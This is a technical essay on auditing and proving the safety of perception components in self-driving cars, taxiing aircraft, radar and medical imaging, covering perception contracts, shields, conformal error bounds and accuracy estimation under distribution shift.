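Someone still has to write the rules, choose thresholds such as the 2.5 metres in the Apollo tests, and check how often the tests miss a known fault. The auditor also needs to check a random sample of the unflagged tracks. If a sample of 3,000 contains no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of the unflagged tracks are wrong. But this sample can't reveal a pedestrian whom every detector missed, because that pedestrian has no track. Finding such pedestrians requires labelling a random sample of the original recordings, and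 for smoke or darkness the recordings must come from a sensor that can detect people in those conditions.

The errors that consistency checks find are easy to understand. An auditor might see a car outlined in two frames but not in the frame between them, or a log entry showing an obstacle on the radar but none on the camera. A prediction error comes with both the expected value, such as "van", and the reported one, such as "bicycle". But if the lidar and the camera both miss a deer for a few metres, the log shows only passed tests for that stretch, as it would on an empty road.

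## Proving safety from a bound on perception error

Engineers can design the rest of the car so that perception errors up to a certain size can't cause a crash, instead of trying to find every error. Suppose a car needs 30 metres to stop and brakes when the estimated gap to a stationary obstacle falls to 40 metres. If the perception component overestimates the gap by 10 metres, the true gap is 30 metres when the car brakes, and it stops just in time. In fog, the component might overestimate by 12 metres, so the car brakes 2 metres too late to avoid a collision. The table assumes that the car slows by 8 metres per second every second, so its speed before braking is about 79 km/h.

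| Overestimate | True gap when the car brakes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40 m | stops 10 m before the obstacle |
| 10 m | 30 m | stops just in time |
| 12 m | 28 m | hits the obstacle at about 20 km/h |
| obstacle not detected | never brakes | hits the obstacle at 79 km/h |

The proof that a 10-metre overestimate is safe takes one subtraction, but it can't show whether the overestimate ever exceeds 10 metres.

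### The two conditions of a perception contract

Researchers call this kind of bound a perception contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines it by two conditions. Let *x* be the true state, such as the actual gap and speed, and *e* the environment, such as fog. The component's output is *h(x, e)*, and *M(x)* is the set of outputs the contract permits in state *x*. *R* is a set of safe states, and the controller can always keep the car within *R* if perception is perfect.

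- Conformance: for every state *x* in *R* and every environment *e* on a stated list, *h(x, e)* is in *M(x)*.
- Correctness: for every state *x* in *R* and every output in *M(x)*, the controller's response keeps the car in *R*.

In the braking example, *R* contains every state in which the car still has room to stop, and *M(x)* contains every estimate up to 10 metres above the true gap. The proof of correctness has two cases. If the estimate is above 40 metres, the true gap is above 30, so the car can safely drive on for the moment. If the estimate is 40 metres or less, the car brakes, and a car that has room to stop still has room once it starts braking. The car therefore never leaves *R*.

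A realistic proof also has to allow for the time between images. At 79 km/h and ten images a second, the car travels 2.2 metres from one image to the next and may start braking that much too late. This reduces the permitted overestimate to 7.8 metres.

The contract in this example doesn't limit underestimates. A component that always reported a gap of zero would satisfy both conditions, and the car would never move. Engineers therefore need a separate limit on unnecessary braking.

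### What the contract leaves to the auditor

The proof covers the controller, but engineers still have to check the proof's physical assumptions. On ice, for instance, the car needs far more than 30 metres to stop. Engineers also have to determine whether conformance holds, and in which environments. Nobody can prove this for a camera in fog, because nobody has an exact description of how fog changes an image and how the network will respond. Engineers can only compare the component's outputs with the true state on recorded data.

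This comparison is simpler than an ordinary audit of errors. Anyone with an accurate measurement of the true gap can check whether the estimate was more than 10 metres too high. An overestimate of 9 metres doesn't count as a violation, so nobody has to judge how dangerous it was. Engineers also don't need to simulate, as Salay and colleagues did, how a series of errors might lead to a crash, because the proof already covers every series of permitted errors.

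However, the contract doesn't reduce the amount of test data needed. To show that violations occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, the auditor needs about 30,000 independent encounters without a violation. Even that wouldn't establish the first condition, which requires conformance in every state and listed environment. A missed obstacle is also a violation, so a detector that ever misses one doesn't strictly conform.

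If the component fails the test in fog, engineers can improve the network or remove fog from the list of environments, though the car then has to recognise fog. They can also make the car drive more slowly. At 60 km/h it needs only about 17 metres to stop, so a controller that still brakes at an estimated 40 metres can tolerate an overestimate of more than 20 metres.

### Correcting estimates on the move

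A car can't check conformance while driving, because it doesn't know the true gap. Miao and colleagues therefore use the contract in reverse. From an output *y*, they work out all the states that could have produced it:

*M*⁻¹(*y*) = all states *x* for which *y* is in *M(x)*

Suppose errors in fog can reach 12 metres in either direction. If the component reports 50 metres, the true gap is between 38 and 62 metres. The correction passes the riskiest value, 38 metres, to the controller, and the car brakes. If errors in clear air never exceed 2 metres, the same report means a gap of at least 48 metres, so the car drives on. A fixed safety margin large enough for fog would make the car brake early in all weather.

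Miao and colleagues prove that this correction keeps the car safe if conformance holds. The true state is then always in the set, so the controller acts on a state at least as risky as the true one. The proof also requires that any action that is safe in one state is safe in every state with a lower risk score. This makes sense for gaps, since braking that is sufficient at 38 metres is also sufficient at 50.

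Steering is harder. If the car could be near either edge of its lane, both positions are equally risky, but steering away from one edge could take it over the other. Miao and colleagues chose the weights in their risk score by trial and error and don't prove that the score has the required property.

They also had to learn the set of possible states from data. They used a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. Running the network repeatedly on the same perception output gives a range of possible states. The data came from three hours of simulated driving in 20 weather conditions, which yielded about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs.

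In the main test, a simulated car with cruise control followed another car along a lane, using one network to detect the car ahead and another to detect the lane. Three tracks, three controllers and six kinds of weather made 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them when it used true positions from the simulator. When it used the networks' outputs instead, it hit the car ahead or left its lane in 45 scenarios, including every one with fog or rain.

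The correction made 33 of these 45 scenarios (73%) safe. On average, they took 2.8% longer than with perfect perception, so the car didn't become safe just by driving very slowly. But Miao and colleagues chose extreme weather in which the networks failed, so 73% isn't an estimate of how often the correction would prevent an accident on real roads.

In the logs of the other 12 scenarios, they found moments when the true state lay outside the predicted set. Conformance had failed, so the proof no longer applied. This explanation is probably incomplete. In a separate test, the set contained the true state for only 91.2% of the data, or about one violation in every 11 outputs, so violations probably also occurred in many of the scenarios that ended safely.

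The results also varied between controllers, although all three used the same networks and correction. The correction made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller, but only 12 and 6 with the others. Some controllers apparently recover from a violation that would take another off the road, so an auditor who counts only violations will miss this difference.

### Taxiing aircraft and error probabilities

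An absolute bound is useless if a network occasionally outputs almost anything, because *M(x)* would then have to contain nearly every output, and no controller could be safe for all of them. Engineers can instead estimate how often each error occurs and calculate the probability of an accident.

Researchers have tried to prove safety this way on TaxiNet, a system in which a network estimates an aircraft's position on the runway from camera images and a controller steers it along the centreline. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) adopts a version from earlier studies that has 16 states, one for each combination of five sideways positions and three headings, plus one for failure. An earlier analysis by Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and network with a table of probabilities that lists, for each true state, how often the network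 reports each possible state.

Software can combine the table with the aircraft's known motion to calculate the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline. Suppose the network outputs "right" for 2% of images taken when the aircraft is on the far left, and the controller responds by steering further left. If one wrong turn is enough to take the aircraft out of the safe area, each step on the far left carries a 2% risk of leaving it.

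The calculation assumes that errors in the same state are independent from one step to the next, but errors in consecutive video frames often are not. Anyone auditing the table should therefore also check recorded sequences for repeated errors.

The probabilities in the table are themselves uncertain. If the network reports the wrong position in 10 of 200 images, the best estimate of the error rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.4% to 9.0%. Scarbro and Mangal use the whole interval in a shield, which blocks actions that are too likely to be unsafe.

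Their worked example has two states, which we can call "left" and "right" of the centreline. The shield starts with a probability of 40% to 60% that the aircraft is on the left. The network now reports "left". It does this with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 if the aircraft really is on the left, and 0.2 to 0.4 if it is on the right. The lowest possible updated probability of "left" is:

(0.4 × 0.7) ÷ (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 54%

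The highest is 87%. Suppose steering right is safe only if the aircraft is on the left, and the shield requires an action to have at least a 60% probability of being safe. The shield will block steering right, because the true probability could be as low as 54%. A shield that used only the middle of each interval would calculate 73% and allow it.

In simulated 20-step runs on TaxiNet, the aircraft failed in 25.5% of runs with the interval shield and 35.5% with a shield based on single estimates. It got stuck because the shield blocked every action in 21.5% of runs with the interval shield and 15.5% with the single-estimate shield. With 200 runs for each shield, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in failures is about 1 to 19 percentage points. The interval shield therefore probably does reduce failures, but a system that fails in a quarter of such short runs is far too unsafe for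 an airport.

Scarbro and Mangal also prove a lower limit on the probability of staying safe. If the shield requires each action to be safe with probability β, and a safe action keeps the system in the safe area with probability γ, then over *H* steps:

probability of staying safe ≥ (βγ)ᴴ

This holds only if the true error rates lie within the intervals. Engineers can ensure that, with a chosen level of confidence, by collecting enough labelled data and making the intervals wide enough. On TaxiNet, γ is 1. With β at 0.95, the guaranteed probability of avoiding failure over 20 steps is 36%, while the aircraft avoided failure in 66% of runs. Over 200 steps, the guarantee falls below 0.01%. To guarantee 99.9% over 20 steps, β would have to be about 0.99995, and a shield that strict might block almost everything.

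### Testing whether the model fits a new environment

Engineers can reuse a proof in a new place only if the error probabilities there still lie within the old intervals. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, point out that earlier work on perception contracts did not examine what happens when the images change. They developed a test for this and tried it on a simulated agent that must reach a target using noisy estimates of its position.

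They divided the agent's map into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates on each to calculate the intervals. For each new environment, they recorded 1,000 runs and worked out which error probabilities were plausible there. The test score for a tile is the probability that its new error rates all lie within the old intervals, and the overall score is the median across tiles.

The overall score was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four data sets from the original environment, and 0.00 in ten environments where the estimates had a constant bias. The test separated the two groups perfectly, but all ten biases were large. They reduced the agent's success rate from 100% to between 2.5% and about 50%. Peper and colleagues left out environments with smaller biases because they couldn't establish whether these were outside the model.

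The median can also hide local problems. The estimates could be badly wrong on almost half the tiles without affecting the overall score much, and those tiles might include the only dangerous part of the map. An auditor should at least look at the worst tiles, although Peper and colleagues warn that a tile with little data can get a low score for that reason alone.

People don't have to repeat the proof in the new environment, but the test needs the true state there, so they still have to obtain new labels or accurate measurements.

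### Error bounds from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for calculating an error bound from a sample of past errors, called calibration data. For the braking example, engineers could proceed as follows:

1. Choose 99 encounters at random from the operating domain and measure how far the component overestimates the gap in each.
2. Sort the overestimates from smallest to largest.
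3. For a 95% bound, take the value at position (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95.

Suppose the 95th value is 6 metres. The engineers can then claim that the overestimate in the next encounter will be at most 6 metres with a probability of at least 95%. In general, for *n* calibration encounters and a permitted failure rate of α, the bound *q* is the value at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and:

P(next overestimate ≤ *q*) ≥ 1 − α

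If the next encounter comes from the same source as the other 99, its overestimate is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 95 of those places, it is no larger than the 95th calibration value. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works or whether its errors follow a bell curve.

A 6-metre bound is well within the 10 metres that the car can tolerate, but a 95% guarantee would allow a violation in 1 of every 20 encounters. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the engineers need at least 9,999 encounters and have to use the largest overestimate as the bound. This is fewer than the 30,000 encounters required by the rule of three because the conformal guarantee is only an average over all the calibration samples that the engineers might have drawn. With 9,999 encounters, there is a 37% chance that their sample produces a bound that fails more often than 1 in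 10,000. Using 30,000 encounters reduces this chance to 5%.

The guarantee also averages over conditions. Suppose 8% of encounters happen in fog, and the bound holds in 99% of clear encounters but only 50% of foggy ones. It still holds in about 95% of all encounters, which satisfies the guarantee. The engineers could calculate a separate bound for fog, but they would need enough foggy encounters for calibration and a reliable way to tell when the car is in fog.

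All of this assumes that the calibration and deployment data are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability. If the engineers calibrate in summer and the car drives in November fog, a new error is no longer equally likely to fall at each place in the ranking. Most of the new errors could be larger than every calibration error. The basic guarantee then no longer applies, although researchers have adapted conformal methods to some kinds of shift.

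Exchangeability can fail even when the weather stays the same. If the calibration data come from cautious human drivers and the automated car follows other cars more closely, it will encounter short gaps more often. Scarbro and Mangal's intervals don't depend on how often the car is in each state, because the errors are measured separately in each true state. But the intervals aren't guaranteed to hold in fog that changes the error rates within a state. They can cover some such changes only because limited data make them wide. With ten times as many images, they would be about a third as wide and would cover fewer such changes.

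A valid error bound can still be too wide for the controller to complete its task. In another comparison on TaxiNet, with no shift between calibration and use, Scarbro and Mangal tested their shields against a conformal one. At its safest setting, the conformal shield allowed failures in only 12.5% of runs but left the aircraft stuck in 85.5%. The interval shield allowed failures in 32% and left the aircraft stuck in 46%. A simpler shield that used single estimates completed up to 38% of runs safely, compared with at most 25% for the conformal shield. These figures differ from the earlier ones because this comparison used different perception data.

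### Can anyone prove safety on an open road?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing safety claims for AI systems on proofs. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves either that the system meets the specification or an upper bound on the probability that it doesn't. In a car, the world model would have to include the errors that the camera and network can make, which a perception contract describes.

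Dalrymple and colleagues argue that test results also depend on assumptions about the world. A world model makes these assumptions explicit, so other people can challenge them and the car can monitor some. Dalrymple and colleagues answer critics who think the world is too complex to model by arguing that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs that could be wrong.

They add that a proof can take the model's own uncertainty into account. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε per step, then a system proved safe over *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is a demanding standard for perception, because at ten images a second, an hour of driving has 36,000 steps. If ε is 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of safety for that hour is less than 3%. If ε is 1 in a million, it is about 96%.

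*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a narrower case for proof. It relies on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules on matters such as safe distances and right of way. According to the post, a car that follows these rules will not cause accidents if its sensors are correct, although an accident may still be unavoidable if a pedestrian suddenly runs into the road.

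In the comments on *proveably safe self driving cars*, the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich objects that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". A controller can drive cautiously only if the perception component detects when it is uncertain. Dietterich considers this problem solved for ordinary noise in familiar situations. For unfamiliar objects, the network must represent them differently from familiar ones, and he believes nobody can guarantee that it will. For example, if a network has never encountered a kangaroo, its internal numbers for a kangaroo on the road might be almost the same as those for an empty road, and nothing would then prompt the car to slow down. He expects large vision models trained on varied images to make this less likely, but not to rule it out.

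The post's author accepts the general objection but maintains that it doesn't affect the narrow claim about driving. This is reasonable for the driving rules alone, but they take the position of other road users as given. One rule requires the car to be able to stay at least 50 centimetres away from a pedestrian. SMIRK's requirements allow position errors of the same size, so a car that kept exactly 50 centimetres from the reported position could touch the person. Another commenter points out that the car may also be wrong about the road's layout or how slippery it is.

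Dietterich's objection also limits the usefulness of the formula (1 − ε)ⁿ. Engineers can estimate how often a network misjudges gaps in fog by driving in fog, but they can't estimate this way how often it will fail on a vehicle that nobody has built yet. Dalrymple and colleagues are right that ordinary testing has the same weakness, but that doesn't give engineers a value for ε. On a public road, a proof can cover only the conditions that engineers have listed. It can come much closer to covering everything that happens in a closed warehouse, where the operator can control what enters and keep the list of objects short.

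Another commenter doubts that provably safe code could control an unsafe driving system by restricting its outputs, because the restrictions would be either too tight for the car to drive well or too loose to prove safety. The TaxiNet results support this concern, since the shield with the fewest failures left the aircraft stuck in most runs. A more accurate network would let any shield permit more actions, though, so the results don't show that the problem is unsolvable.

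Dietterich suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. The post's author agreed and changed the title. Dietterich also recommends treating safety as something an organisation has to maintain after release, by investigating anomalies and near misses and updating the design. He thinks budget cuts and staff turnover are often the biggest threat to this work. For instance, if a carmaker switches to a cheaper camera, the braking proof remains valid, but someone has to notice the change and test conformance again.

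## Why audit results stop holding when conditions change

Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 10% in fog. If 1% of the encounters in the test happen in fog, its average miss rate is:

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% = about 0.2%

The detector passes an audit with a limit of 0.5%, and the carmaker sells the car on a coast where 20% of encounters happen in fog. The average there is:

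0.80 × 0.1% + 0.20 × 10% = about 2.1%

The car now misses ten times as many pedestrians as expected from the audit, although the detector's performance in clear air and in fog has not changed.

An auditor can correct this without new images if the test log records the weather. Each test encounter gets a weight:

weight = share of its condition in use ÷ share of its condition in the test

Each foggy encounter gets a weight of 20 (0.20 ÷ 0.01) and each clear one a weight of 0.81 (0.80 ÷ 0.99), which gives the correct average of 2.1%. But the result then depends heavily on a few encounters. A test with 30,000 encounters contains 300 in fog, and the detector misses about 30 of those. The 95% interval for the miss rate in fog is about 7% to 14%, so the reweighted average could be anywhere between 1.5% and 2.9%.

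Reweighting gives the wrong result if the error rate within a condition changes. If the coastal fog is thicker than the fog in the test and the detector misses 40% of pedestrians in it, the true average miss rate is 8.1%, but reweighting still gives 2.1%. Reweighting also cannot be used for a condition missing from the test. If 5% of encounters happen in snow and the test contains none, the weight for snow is 5% divided by zero, which is undefined.

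The correction also depends on knowing why the data changed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show this with a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. In one scenario, customers actually used the service less. In another, a database fault recorded no activity for a random half of them. Reweighting estimated the model's F1 score to within 0.01 in the first scenario but was off by 0.16 in the second, where assuming no change was off by 0.09. A method that assumes a recording fault was off by 0.41 in the first scenario and 0.05 in the second. When both changes happened together, both methods did worse than assuming no change.

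Cameras have a problem similar to the one in these customer records. Fog and a greasy lens both reduce contrast. An auditor who mistakes grease for fog will give extra weight to the wrong test images, when the lens only needs cleaning.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The most reliable way to measure a miss rate in new conditions is to label new data. Because labelling is slow, researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled images. The simplest method uses the network's average confidence as the estimate, so an average of 90% gives an estimated error rate of 10%. This accuracy estimate tends to be too high because networks often assign high confidence to wrong answers on unfamiliar images.

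Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a confidence threshold instead. With invented numbers, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on 1,000 labelled images from the old conditions and count its errors. Say there are 50.
2. Find the confidence level that exactly 50 of these images fall below. Say it is 0.62.
3. Run the network on 1,000 unlabelled images from the new conditions. If 180 fall below 0.62, the estimated error rate is 18%.

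Those 180 images aren't necessarily the ones the network got wrong, because some high-confidence answers will be wrong and some low-confidence ones right. The threshold is set so that these two groups are the same size in the old data and cancel out, and the method assumes that they still cancel out in the new data.

Garg and colleagues tested this on many collections of images and text. The estimate was usually within 5 percentage points of the true accuracy when the shift came from noise, blur or a different way of collecting photographs. It was much worse when the new images showed unfamiliar kinds of a familiar class, as when a network that learned "dog" from terriers has to classify greyhounds. On four such collections, the average error ranged from about 7 to 18 points for the better version of the method and from 22 to 30 points for plain average confidence.

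The method also provably works in a simple model with one reliable cue and one misleading cue, even if the misleading cue becomes more or less common. But it overestimates accuracy if the strongest values of the reliable cue disappear, as might happen when fog removes the sharpest outlines.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Other methods compare several networks. Counting how often two networks give the same answer requires no labels, and Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that this count can often predict how accuracy will change.

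They take a set of networks and measure how often each pair agrees on old images and on new ones. Each pair becomes a point on a graph, with old agreement on one axis and new agreement on the other. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the points often lie close to a straight line. When they do, the networks' accuracies lie close to almost the same line:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = *a* × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + *b*

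The transformation Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The auditor gets *a* and *b* from the agreement between networks, and gets the old accuracy from the old labels, so the new accuracy is the only unknown.

For small photographs with synthetic fog, the agreement line had *a* = 0.870 and *b* = −0.239. For a network that is right on 95% of clear images, Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, so the formula gives 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.19, which corresponds to an accuracy of 88.3% on foggy images. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%, so the estimate is about 0.9 percentage points too high.

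The table shows the average error of a fuller version of the method, which also uses each network's agreement with the others. R² measures how closely the agreement points follow a line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| New data | Agreement method | Confidence threshold | R² of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with synthetic fog | 1.5 points | 1.8 points | 0.996 |
| Photographs with synthetic snow | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.974 |
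| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.995 |
| Cancer tissue from a different hospital | 5.5 | 11.9 | 0.226 |
| Wildlife cameras | 5.0 | 12.1 | 0.424 |

An auditor can calculate R² without labels, so a low value can serve as a warning that the estimate may be poor. A team also doesn't have to train dozens of networks, since copies saved during a single training run gave average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two collections.

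A high R² is still encouraging rather than conclusive, because nobody has proved that the two lines must match. The estimates are also too coarse for strict limits. An error of 1.5 percentage points is small for a classifier that is wrong 12% of the time, but it is 150 times a permitted miss rate of 1 in 10,000. An auditor can use these methods to judge that a component has probably become much worse, but not to show that it still meets such a limit.

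### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift. A simplified hospital example shows why. A detector examines 1,000 scans, 200 of which show tumours. It finds 160 of the tumours, misses 40 and raises 40 false alarms, so it flags 200 scans in total. At a new hospital, it flags 350 of 1,000 scans, and nobody has labelled any of them. At least three explanations fit:

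| What changed at the new hospital | Tumours | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| More scans look suspicious, but flagged and unflagged scans are each as likely to show a tumour as before | 313 | 33 | 70 |
| More patients have tumours, which look the same as before | 400 | 80 | 30 |
| The scanner produces marks that the detector mistakes for tumours | 200 | 40 | 190 |

The detector is wrong on about 10% of scans in the first case, 11% in the second and 23% in the third. It misses more than twice as many tumours in the second case as in the first.

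Someone who looks at the images may be able to rule out the third explanation. But the proof applies even to an auditor who knows the complete distribution of labeled old images and unlabeled new ones. If two different sets of correct labels are compatible with everything the auditor knows, some classifier will be more accurate under one than under the other. The auditor therefore needs assumptions that determine the probability of each label for every image. Anyone who knew those probabilities could also build the best possible classifier, so in general, estimating accuracy is as hard as solving the original task.

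A method can still work well when its assumptions hold. The difficulty is that the unlabelled data can't confirm all of them.

### Radar and object detectors

Confidence can be extremely misleading on data other than photographs. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used recordings from a radar on the Chinese coast, made about once an hour over nearly three days. The sea ranged from fairly calm to rough, and waves produce echoes that can hide a ship or resemble one. The researchers trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, and tested each on the other 70.

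Error estimates based on the confidence threshold were off by 27 percentage points on average, with recordings with high and low error rates weighted equally. They underestimated the errors most when the detector performed worst, which is when an operator most needs a warning.

Zang and colleagues compare the detector's outputs with the mix of classes in its training data. If half of the training echoes contained a target and the detector now reports targets in 80%, at least 30% of its answers must be wrong, provided that half of the echoes still contain targets. Their method measures how much probability would have to move between classes for the outputs to match the training mix. The best version's estimates were off by 2 points, or 6 when the detector had to distinguish five classes.

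This accuracy depends on the mix of classes staying about the same. Two of the targets were steel buoys anchored in front of the radar, so the experiment was well suited to that assumption. If a fishing fleet arrived, the detector could correctly report more ships, and the method would count many of those reports as errors.

Object detectors are harder to assess because they have to find each object as well as classify it. A typical detector draws many overlapping candidate boxes and keeps only the one with the highest confidence in each cluster. In *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025) use the discarded boxes to estimate whether detections are right. A detection is probably right if a high-confidence box has many other high-confidence candidates around it, but when the candidates all line up with a low-confidence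 box, the detector has probably repeated the same mistake.

Yoo and colleagues turn these two patterns into scores and fit a formula that predicts mean average precision (mAP) from them. mAP ranges from 0 to 100 and reflects missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes. They fitted the formula on labelled images from several data sets, altered with effects such as fog, snow and noise, and tested it on an unaltered data set left out of the fitting.

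For pedestrians, the typical error was 3.6 points, compared with 6.6 for the confidence threshold and 6.2 for the method in *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024), which disturbs the network slightly and measures how far its boxes move. An error of 3.6 points is still considerable, since the detectors often scored below 40. mAP also doesn't directly measure how often a detector misses pedestrians. If the detector draws no candidate box for a pedestrian, that pedestrian adds nothing to either score, so these methods are weakest at detecting the most dangerous errors.

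*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) estimates a network's performance with help from a large general-purpose model, on the grounds that the network's own biases grow when conditions change. The paper reports substantial improvements over earlier methods. The second model helps only if it performs better than the network in the new conditions, and in thick fog both may miss a pedestrian.

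### Accuracy at new hospitals

Medical studies provide direct evidence, because researchers can label data from a second hospital and compare the results. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, covers six models tested both at the original hospital and elsewhere, and all six did somewhat worse elsewhere. The largest drops were often in specificity, the share of healthy patients whom a model correctly clears. One model trained to find fractures in younger patients raised many more false alarms on older ones. Six studies are too few to establish how large the typical drop is.

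Patients can differ even when the type of examination stays the same. In *Deep learning for tubes and lines detection in critical illness*, Saiviroonporn, Tongdee and Wongveerasin tested a model that locates medical tubes on chest X-rays. Its developers had trained it on general patients elsewhere, and it performed poorly in a local intensive care unit. The researchers recommend that hospitals test commercial products on their own patients, especially those in critical care.

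In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 18.8% of the reviewed studies tested their models on outside data. Those that did usually found lower performance than on their own data. Teams with good models may be more willing to test them elsewhere, so the published drops could be smaller than those a hospital should expect.

Conditions can also change within the same hospital. Kore and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. They tracked the accuracy of a classifier trained to detect 14 kinds of abnormality, but this did not reveal that the data had changed.

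A change in conditions may not visibly lower a classifier's average accuracy, for one of two reasons. The change may be harmless to the classifier, for instance if it still recognises the cloudy areas that a new disease causes in the lungs. Or the harm may be too small to notice in an average. If a new disease affects 2% of patients and the classifier fails on all of them, its accuracy falls by about 2 points. With 500 labelled X-rays a month and an accuracy of 90%, that drop is within the monthly figure's 95% margin of error, which is 2.6 points either side.

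A hospital could monitor the images themselves, but this can raise alarms about changes that don't matter, such as a new font for the date in the corner. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) evaluate monitors for chest X-rays and separate whether a shift can be detected, whether it is relevant to the task, and whether it is harmful. For a safety case, whether a shift makes the classifier miss disease matters much more than whether it is easy to detect.

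### Weather and new vehicles

Weather can reduce accuracy even on simple tasks. According to the lines Baek and colleagues fitted, a network with 95% accuracy on small, clear photographs has about 87% accuracy on photographs with synthetic fog and 83% on those with synthetic snow.

On the road, the effects can be much worse. In simulations by Miao and colleagues, the car crashed or left its lane in every scenario with fog or rain, though they had deliberately chosen extreme weather.

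Moving a sensor can affect a detector's performance as much as a change in the weather. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) reports tests of four lidar detectors on scans from a bicycle, before and after they were retrained on software-generated labels for the new scans. Retraining raised one detector's pedestrian score by 114%, so it had previously reached less than half of what it could achieve on the bicycle. The gap between the best and worst detectors also shrank, from 15.1 points to 5.4. Pedestrians remained the hardest class, probably because the lidar was mounted so low.

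Engineers could not have predicted these results from the detectors' average scores on their original vehicles. The National Academies' report warns of a similar problem with simulation. Developers often have to simulate rare, dangerous situations, and a detector may perform worse in real ones.

### Error bounds that allow for shift

A conformal error bound, such as "at most 6 metres in 95% of encounters", is valid if new encounters come from the same source as the calibration data. Statisticians have adapted the method to some changes in conditions, but each version replaces this assumption with another.

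Weighted conformal prediction applies the weights from the fog example to the calibration errors. Suppose the engineers have 1,000 calibration encounters, ten of them in fog, and the ten foggy overestimates are all larger than the clear ones. If fog now makes up 20% of encounters, each foggy encounter has a weight of 20, for a total of 200, and the 990 clear ones have a total weight of 800. The next encounter also has a weight, which is 20 if it happens in fog. The calculation uses the cautious assumption that this encounter's error is infinitely large.

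The total weight is therefore 1,020. For a 95% bound, the errors up to the bound must carry at least 95% of this, or 969. Leaving out the largest foggy error leaves 980, which is enough, but leaving out the two largest leaves only 960, so the bound is the second-largest of the ten foggy errors. For a 99% bound, the errors would need a weight of 1,010, but the weights of all 1,000 calibration errors total only 1,000, so there is no finite bound.

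This version assumes that the weights are correct, that every new condition appears in the calibration data, and that errors within each condition behave as before. It therefore fails in the same cases as ordinary reweighting.

Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about how conditions change. It adjusts the failure rate that it uses to calculate the bound after each encounter:

new rate = current rate + γ × (target rate − *v*)

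Here *v* is 1 if the last error exceeded the bound and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 5% and γ at 0.01, each violation lowers the rate by 0.95 percentage points and widens the bound, while each success raises the rate by 0.05 points. Over a long period, the share of violations approaches 5% however the weather changes.

The car has to determine soon afterwards whether each error exceeded the bound. It may be able to do this for a distance estimate by measuring the gap again from closer up, but not for a pedestrian it never detects. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average. When fog arrives, it might take five violations in a row to bring the rate from 5% down to 0.25%, and any of them could be a collision.

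A third approach assumes a limit on how much the distribution can change. If the probability of any event differs by at most δ between calibration and use, a 95% bound still holds with a probability of at least 95% − δ. Engineers who expect a δ of 3 points can therefore calculate a 98% bound to guarantee at least 95% in use. But the change from 1% to 20% fog makes δ at least 19 points, which reduces the guarantee for a 95% bound to 76% at best. Engineers also have to justify their value of δ, and they can't tell from unlabelled images whether the errors on similar-looking images have changed.

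### Error groups and labels that go out of date

A list of known error groups covers only the data the auditor searched. The detector that misses 30% of people pushing bicycles and 0.4% of everyone else has an overall miss rate of 1% when 2% of people are pushing bicycles. If that share rises to 10%, the overall miss rate rises to 3.4%. The auditor can predict this increase by reweighting, because the group is already known. But if all the recordings came from a dry summer, searching them could not reveal that the detector also misses people under umbrellas.

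Tools that engineers fit to known shifts have a similar weakness. Garg and colleagues took an older method, which estimates accuracy from the change in average confidence, and corrected it using labelled examples of shift among familiar kinds of animals. On unfamiliar kinds, the correction reduced the method's average error from 24 points to 13, but the confidence threshold had an average error of 10 points without such examples.

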